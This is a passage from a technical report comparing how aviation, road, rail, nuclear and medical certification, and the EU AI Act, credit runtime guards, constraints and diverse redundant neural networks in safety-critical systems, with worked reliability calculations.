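By these definitions, a system is hybrid if a network identifies objects and a reasoning program applies aviation rules to them. A network trained with a physics penalty probably still counts as machine learning, since it uses no rules in flight. A guard that compares a speed with a limit is ordinary software. Proposed Issue 03 therefore matters most to applicants with a reasoning program, while those with constrained networks or simple guards can already use Issue 02 and DO-178C.

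Neither EASA's announcement of Issue 03 nor its September 2026 overview for Asia-Pacific authorities mentions any credit for running two different models. The overview does give credit for independent checks on AI tools that organisations use in their work (EASA, 2026). A tool needs qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose, if someone relies on its output unchecked, but may not need it if people or other software fully verify that output. A developer who labels training images with an AI model could apply this principle by having people verify every label, but it does not extend to a network in flight whose output nobody can fully check in time.

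### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead of general guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it uses *issue papers*, in which the FAA and an applicant agree on how to show compliance when the existing rules do not fit. The FAA wants to begin with models that do not change after approval and with functions whose failure would do little harm. It also regards experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience.

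Collins used this route for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilots. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilots decide whether to follow the advice, and the function has level D. Collins chose this function partly because it let both sides work out what evidence a network needs with little risk to flights.

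The company began with a paper that described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could satisfy the rules for several kinds of equipment. The issue paper did not relax the requirements for the network on the grounds that it was only one part of the software.

The case shows that an authority can accept a neural network under existing processes, but it is the easiest kind of case because developers can run the original algorithm to find the right answer for any input. Safety Nets could likewise look up the right answer in a table. No such algorithm exists for finding a pedestrian or another aircraft in an image. The approval also did not depend on a second model or a guard, so it sets no precedent for either. Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes from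 the applicant's side.

The FAA has told manufacturers that it expects requirements based on six properties of the finished model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error on new inputs
- how confident one can be in its outputs
- how much an output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

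A built-in constraint can help with some of these. For example, if a network cannot predict a shorter landing distance for a heavier aircraft, its response to changes in weight is partly known in advance. Expected error is an average, so applicants would have to count dangerous errors separately.

### ED-324/ARP6983 and EASA's second proposal

Manufacturers do not want to prepare separate evidence for Europe and the United States, so the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. It would cover requirements, data, training and verification, after which the existing standards for software and hardware would apply. The aim is for both the European and US authorities to accept it, as they accept DO-178C.

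Its first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The FAA would like more emphasis on testing the finished model and less on the process that produced it. EASA has been concerned mainly about the release date.

Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the new release date for the standard. EASA's September 2026 overview lists the agency's own recent documents and does not mention the standard. The committee may still have published it, but an applicant cannot assume that EASA has accepted it. Even after publication, each authority has to recognise the standard in its own guidance.

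NPA 2025-07 contains general specifications that EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act, and EASA told Halldale that a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned the second proposal for 2026, but the September overview does not mention it either. Linking the specifications to existing rules is a large task because the rules that EASA lists for amendment cover pilots, air traffic controllers, aerodromes, ground handling and drone airspace, as well as all the related certification specifications. Until those rules are amended, applicants in Europe have to agree special conditions with EASA project by project, which in practice resembles the American route.

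### Evidence for a constrained model

Suppose that a network estimates how much runway an aircraft needs to land. A hard constraint raises any estimate below the flight manual's figure to that figure. Under the current guidance, an applicant would probably prepare the following:

- a written requirement that gives the source of the rule, its units, the weights, winds and runway conditions for which it holds, and the experts who reviewed it
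- evidence that the manual's figures and the measured inputs are correct, since any error in them can pass straight into the output
- the usual DO-178C evidence for the correction step, which is ordinary code
- test results from before and after correction, on landings that the developers did not use in training or design
- checks on the version of the network that runs in the aircraft
- a plan for recording corrections in service and for assessing each retrained version

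The test results need to include dangerous errors as well as compliance with the rule. Suppose the applicant tests 30,000 landings and defines an estimate more than 100 m too short as dangerous. The original network makes 60 such errors, and the constraint removes 45 of them. The other 15 occur on slush, where the manual's figure is too low. Every output now obeys the rule and the rate of dangerous errors has fallen by three quarters, but it is still 5 in 10,000. The applicant can say only with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 8 in 10,000.

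The checks on the installed version matter because developers usually convert a network for the aircraft's computer, often by rounding its weights. EASA expects them to show that the conversion does not degrade the network's behaviour. A restriction to non-negative weights still holds after rounding, because rounding cannot make a non-negative number negative. But a limit that a solver proved for the original network may not hold for the converted one, so the developers would have to repeat the proof.

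With a soft constraint, the evidence would be a measured rate of violations, with a confidence interval, for that version of the network.

A constraint inside the network belongs to the same item as the network, so it would not justify a lower assurance level. If the developers build the correction as separate software and protect it from faults in the network, it becomes a second item. They could then request a lower assurance level for the network, but only for failure conditions that the correction can prevent, and it does not prevent the errors on slush.

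### Evidence for a pair of diverse models

Suppose one network detects other aircraft in camera images, another detects them in radar data, and the system warns the pilots if either network finds one. The system misses an aircraft only if both networks fail, but an error in either network is enough to cause a false warning. The applicant could therefore justify lower assurance levels only for missed aircraft. If a false warning could be hazardous, each network would need level B, which EASA excludes.

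If a missed aircraft is classified as hazardous and a false warning only as major, the applicant could propose level C for both networks. Each network would need its own complete evidence, because neither set of tests can replace the other. The software that combines their answers would need level B, because a fault in it can make the result wrong even when both networks are right.

To claim independence, the applicant would have to list everything that went into each network: recordings, labels, labelling instructions, pretrained weights, training software, conversion software and people. For each item the networks share, the applicant would have to either explain why an error in it could not make both networks miss the same aircraft, or have the item checked at level B. That explanation would be hard to give if the radar network's labels came from boxes that people drew on the camera images.

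The applicant would also run both networks on recordings from the same flights and count how often both miss an aircraft. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on one test set invalidates guarantees about new inputs unless developers control the process carefully. The applicant therefore needs to test the chosen pair on flights that weren't used to choose it.

Such a test could reveal a serious overlap, but it could not prove that the pair is good enough. If 20 aircraft each fly 1,000 hours without a joint miss, the 3/*n* upper bound on the joint miss rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 1,500 times the limit for a hazardous condition. The case for level C would therefore rest mainly on the inventory and the common mode analysis, and the applicant would have to keep both up to date. If the developers later retrained the radar network on labels from the camera network, each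 network could still meet its own objectives, but the argument for the lower levels would no longer hold.

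## How road, rail, nuclear and medical certification treats them

In aviation, two independent items can together meet a high assurance level. Several other sectors have a similar rule, often derived from the general standard IEC 61508. Committees wrote these rules to address programming mistakes and broken hardware, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when its code is correct and its hardware works.

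### General functional safety

IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in factories, chemical plants and other industrial settings. Its assurance levels, called *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each have a range of failure rates. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the 3/*n* bound to the highest failure probability each level allows.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use | Failure-free demands needed |
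|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |

Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures, but for design faults they mostly follow methods the standard prescribes for each level. If a system fails only when two sufficiently independent elements both contain a fault, engineers may claim one level higher for the pair than for each element, so two elements developed to SIL 2 can together meet SIL 3.

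At SIL 4, the standard highly recommends diverse programs written from different requirements, but gives a weaker recommendation to those written from the same requirements. This fits the experiments in which separate teams working from one specification made the same mistakes.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, extends this approach to AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a machine controlled by AI, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. Its architectural measures are those described in earlier sections: switching to a conventional backup when a detector finds a problem, supervising the AI with fixed limits, and combining redundant or diverse models. A technical report contains no requirements, so developers get no formal credit for following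 it.

ISO and IEC are writing a specification, TS 22440, that contains requirements. One part sets out the requirements, another gives examples, and the third is meant to give guidance on methods and architectures, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* proposal. ISO/IEC reports that comments on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, so at least that part was still unfinished then.

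### Splitting a requirement between two car systems

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs) from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers set the level by how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily people could avoid the harm.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains how engineers can split one safety requirement into two redundant ones with lower safety levels. They might do this because a complex component cannot meet a high level, or because its supplier did not follow ISO 26262. They can also leave one element with ordinary quality management and no safety level.

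| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A; B and B; D and ordinary quality management |
| C | B and A; C and ordinary quality management |
| B | A and A; B and ordinary quality management |

The last split in each row suits a runtime guard. A guard at level D can protect a network that has no safety level, but only if the guard can satisfy the requirement alone. It can do this for "never steer more than 2° at motorway speed", but not for "brake for a pedestrian in the lane" if it gets its list of pedestrians from the network.

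A hard constraint inside a network may count as one of the error-detection mechanisms that ISO 26262 lists, but, as in aviation, it does not justify a split. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) says these mechanisms include range checks, plausibility checks, external monitoring and diverse software design. For ML components, it interprets diverse design as using different kinds of model or different training data.

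Diversity can count as good practice without lowering a system's required safety integrity level. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the standard makes no recommendation on running independent channels in parallel at levels A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

### Whether two neural networks could qualify

Suppose a car has a level D requirement to brake for a pedestrian in its lane, and its makers want to split that requirement between two level B networks, one using a camera and the other lidar.

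Each network would have to fulfil the requirement alone. This excludes some of the most useful pairs, because engineers often add a sensor to cover conditions in which the other one fails. If the camera network cannot find pedestrians in the dark and the lidar network cannot find them in heavy spray, neither meets the requirement throughout the operational design domain. The pair therefore does not qualify, even though it may be much safer than either network alone.

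The networks would also have to be sufficiently independent, but ISO 26262 sets no numerical threshold for this. As for an aircraft, the developers would look for anything that could make both networks fail, and two networks trained on the same labelled scenes should not count as independent enough. The case for independence is stronger if the networks have separate sensors, labels and teams. Even then, the developers should also count how often both networks fail together, because Gottschalk and colleagues found correlated errors even between networks trained on separate data.

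*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes at least three redundant components with different models, training data and development teams. The paper identifies no way to lower a component's safety integrity level after the hazard analysis, except by splitting the safety requirement across redundant components as ISO 26262 already allows. Without a valid split, each component might still need the original level.

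Another approach is to check independence while the car is running. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which software verifies that redundant subsystems are independent and diverse, then configures suitable monitors and voters. Software can check whether two modules run on separate processors, but it would need a trustworthy record of how each module's network was trained to check whether both learned from the same labels.

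The system also needs a safe fallback for when the networks disagree. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard tacitly assumes that switching off a faulty function makes the vehicle safe. This works for cruise control, because a driver takes over, but a driverless car has to keep steering.

Even a valid split would cover only part of the problem, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a bug in the code that runs a network or a corrupted file of weights. It doesn't cover a network whose code works correctly but which misses a pedestrian in a long cape because its training data included no one dressed that way.

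### Standards for errors without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when a car works as designed. Developers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or a person in an unusual costume, and test how the car responds. They then improve the function or restrict where it operates. They also search for dangerous situations they had not thought of, and show that the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified.

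ISO 21448 has no assurance levels to split, so developers can claim credit for a second model only through its effect on the car's behaviour. They could use a measured rate of joint failures directly, provided the test conditions were realistic and the two models' false alarms did not create a new hazard. They could claim credit for a guard or a constraint in the same way. ISO 21448 therefore comes closer than ISO 26262 to testing whether these measures prevent dangerous failures.

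ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) addresses AI specifically and includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can publish before experts agree on a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe enough. It lists topics the argument must cover but lets developers choose and defend their own targets. Developers could therefore claim credit for any of the measures if they had evidence for it.

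### A driverless freight train

Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, where platform doors and fences keep people and objects away. On an open railway, the train has to detect obstacles itself. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska calculated whether cameras could do this safely enough for freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board.

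They set the limit at 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. Passenger trains would need a stricter limit, because a collision would endanger more people.

The design has three modules. Each has two channels, a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The system therefore overlooks an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or the voters, which combine their outputs, fail.

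| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | Assumed | 4% |
| Both channels in a module miss it | 0.04² | 0.16% |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Obstacles or degraded images | Two a day, assumed | 0.083 per hour |
| Dangerous misses | 0.083 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The result is almost 300 times better than the limit. The paper gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, although its own formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the final figure. The assumed 4% is not optimistic, since the published results the researchers cite suggested that neither type of channel could yet do better than 2%.

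The calculation depends on all six channels failing independently. The next table shows what happens if the channels share some misses.

| Share of one channel's misses that all six share | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only what chance would produce | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.3% of it |
| 0.003% | 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 times |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 330 times |

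If one obstacle in 10,000 were invisible to every camera, perhaps because it was dark and lay in deep shadow, the train would exceed the limit by a factor of about 80, no matter how many cameras it had.

### The train's two statistical tests

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to test whether the channels are independent. For each image, software identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A statistical test (χ²) then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The paper reports no results from this method.

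The test does not measure how often both channels miss the same obstacle, which the calculation depends on. Two channels could rely on different pixels, such as a car's wheels and its outline, and both miss a car covered in snow. Good channels might also fail the test, because both should be looking at the obstacle. Counting joint misses would be more direct, and at these error rates it would not require many images. In 10,000 independent images of obstacles, two channels would both miss about 16 if their errors were independent and about 54 if their errors had a correlation of 0.1.

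That count could be used to check the 0.16% figure for one module, but not the figure for all six channels. Showing directly that the whole system meets 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours without a dangerous miss, or about three and a half years for 1,000 trains running day and night.

Another proposed test looks for types of obstacle that the network does not recognise. The researchers group images that the network treats alike into classes and draw random test images until every class has appeared. They then calculate how many draws would probably reveal an additional class that the network always misses. They prefer this to ordinary random sampling, which needs very large samples to estimate small error rates. But a 95% chance of finding a hidden class that makes up a share *p* of all obstacles still requires about 3/*p* images, the same as in ordinary random sampling.

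Weather is the one common cause the researchers accept they cannot remove. They expect the cameras to detect fog, snow or a sandstorm and stop the train. This is reasonable for fog that blanks out the image, but lighter fog might not trigger the check.

According to the abstract, the hazard rate is acceptable "under certain not unreasonable assumptions". The assumption that the six camera channels are independent is too strong to accept without measurements. The paper also suggests adding radar and lidar.

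European railway rules would not accept the calculation anyway. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that EN 50129, the standard for safety-related signalling electronics, gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. They conclude that the existing railway standards can cover the train's conventional functions, such as responding to a reported obstacle, but that obstacle detection needs a safety case under UL 4600. EN 50716 has since replaced EN 50128, the railway software standard they cite.

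### Why nuclear regulators require diversity

A reactor's protection system often has four identical channels and shuts the reactor down when two of them detect a problem. One channel can fail, or be out of service for repair, without disabling the system. But a mistake in software that all four share could defeat this redundancy, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in its *Guidance for Evaluation of Diversity and Defense-in-Depth*.

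NRC's revised *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) describes how the commission's reviewers should assess protection against hidden design defects in digital systems. Regulators in other countries agree that plants need diversity and several layers of defence against common-cause failures, but they accept different ways of demonstrating this, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). Sizewell B in Britain, for example, has a hard-wired secondary system.

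In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say they expect the same principles of diversity, redundancy and separation to apply to AI. They prefer to use the simplest technology that can stop an AI failure from causing harm. If a conventional system keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range, people may be able to trust the whole system without trusting the AI, the regulators suggest. They also warn that an AI system used at several reactors could introduce a common cause of failure at all of them.

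They add that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. The 3/*n* bound gives a limit for a frozen model, but representative test demands are hard to obtain for a reactor accident that has never happened. An applicant who accepts their view would have to rely on other parts of the plant for the required reliability. The regulators' paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

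### What a guard can support in a British nuclear safety case

British operators must reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking further precautions unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultant's report for ONR, examines how an operator could argue that a system containing AI meets this requirement.

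The simplest argument is that no possible output is dangerous. For example, an AI could adjust the flow through a valve if a mechanical stop kept the flow within limits and every flow within those limits was safe. But a random number generator behind the same stop would be just as safe, so Adelard also expects the operator to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional controller.

If some outputs are dangerous, the operator needs a monitor, and the report assesses three kinds:

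- An *environment monitor* checks whether the inputs are within the operational design domain. The report advises against relying heavily on such monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, because they often depend on the same training data as the model.
- A *health monitor* looks for signs of uncertainty inside the model. The report warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it to calculate reliability.
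- A *behaviour monitor* keeps the outputs within limits known to be safe. Tight limits are easier to check but remove some of the benefit of using AI.

Adelard thinks a conventional system is unlikely to work as a backup, because if it could, the operator would have used it in the first place. Control would normally pass to a person instead. This reasoning applies to a backup that must do the same job, such as recognising objects in an image. A backup that only has to bring the system to a safe state can be much simpler, as a reactor's shutdown system is.

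### Two trial cases

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how British regulators and nuclear companies examined two proposed uses of AI. In one, a model uses video of radioactive sludge dropping to estimate how runny it is, then advises an operator how far to fill a storage container.

In the other, one model looks for defects in X-ray images of welds and another decides whether each defect is acceptable. A human expert reviews only a sample of their decisions. The target is the industry's current standard, which is to detect 90% of unacceptable defects with 95% confidence. By the formula behind the 3/*n* bound, finding 29 out of 29 representative defects would be enough, as would finding 45 out of 46. This is far easier to demonstrate than a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, but it allows the system to miss one unacceptable defect in ten.

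The second weld model classifies the defects that the first one finds, so it is not a backup for the first. If the first finds 95% of the unacceptable defects and the second correctly classifies 95% of those, the system catches only about 90%. A second model that examined the original images independently could recover some of the defects that the first one missed.

ONR found no fundamental reason why either proposal would conflict with existing regulation. In some of the proposed uses, other steps in the work would partly compensate for an AI mistake, and the report notes that the wider system often needs such protection. It suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as experience grows. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and any real application would need its own assessment.

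More specific guidance is still being prepared. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports a recommendation to set up an international group whose topics could include safe operating limits for AI.

### Medical devices

Medical regulators assess a complete device for a stated use, and manufacturers commonly use two international standards to support their applications. One of these, ISO 14971, covers risk management. It prioritizes safe design, then protective measures, then warnings to the user. For an insulin pump, a fixed maximum dose could count as part of the design or as a protective measure, so expert rules clearly fit into the safety argument. The manufacturer must verify that each measure works and check whether it creates new risks. A maximum dose might leave a patient with very high glucose undertreated.

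IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into three classes, from A to C, with C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. As amended in 2015, it requires manufacturers to assume that the software is certain to fail, and lets them lower the class only because of protection outside that software system. If a separate mechanical limiter on a pump ensured that a wrong command could cause at most a minor injury, the software could move from class C to class B, which requires less detailed design documentation.

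Two neural networks in the same software system do not qualify for this reduction. Multiplying their failure rates to show that they rarely fail together would not help, because the classification ignores the probability that the software fails. If the second network ran in a separate system to protect against the first network's failures, its own failure could allow the original harm, so that system might itself need class C.

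If a pair of models gives fewer dangerous doses than one model in a representative study, the manufacturer can use that result as clinical evidence for the device's safety and performance. The evidence must cover the doses that patients would receive, not only the glucose predictions.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. A second model or a fallback controller would count as redundancy, but neither is compulsory. The redundant parts also do not have to be diverse, so a provider could install two copies of one model, which would make the same mistakes.

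The article does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes those sectors' own rules. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies directly to many medical devices and to safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water.

These duties have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

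### The sectors compared

The sectors differ most in how they treat a second model. A pair of camera networks could support a lower integrity level in a car if its makers could show that the networks are independent, but the same pair would get no credit under the rail standard EN 50129 or in determining a medical device's software class.

| Sector | Constraint or guard | Second model | Main evidence | Position in late 2026 |
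|---|---|---|---|---|
| General industry | A conventional guard can provide the safety function | Can raise the pair by one level if the two are independent | Prescribed methods and analysis of common causes | IEC 61508 in use; at least part of TS 22440 still a draft in April |
| Road | A guard can carry the full level if it meets the requirement alone | Can share the level if each model meets the requirement alone and they are independent | Analysis of common causes, tests of driving situations and a safety case | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 in use; ISO/PAS 8800 provisional |
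| Rail | Existing standards cover conventional parts | No credit against design or learning errors under EN 50129 | A safety case under UL 4600, as proposed for freight trains | EN 50129 in use; no quantitative rule for learned obstacle detection when the freight-train paper appeared |
| Nuclear | Regulators favour simple protection outside the AI | Diversity expected against common causes, with no set credit for a second AI model | A safety case for the whole system | Existing rules apply; the joint paper and British reports on AI are not binding |
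| Medicine | Protection outside the software can lower its class | No reduction in class for two models in one software system | Risk management and clinical performance | ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 in use |
| EU AI Act | Backup and fail-safe plans can support robustness | Redundancy can support robustness, with no set credit | Documentation of accuracy and robustness | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
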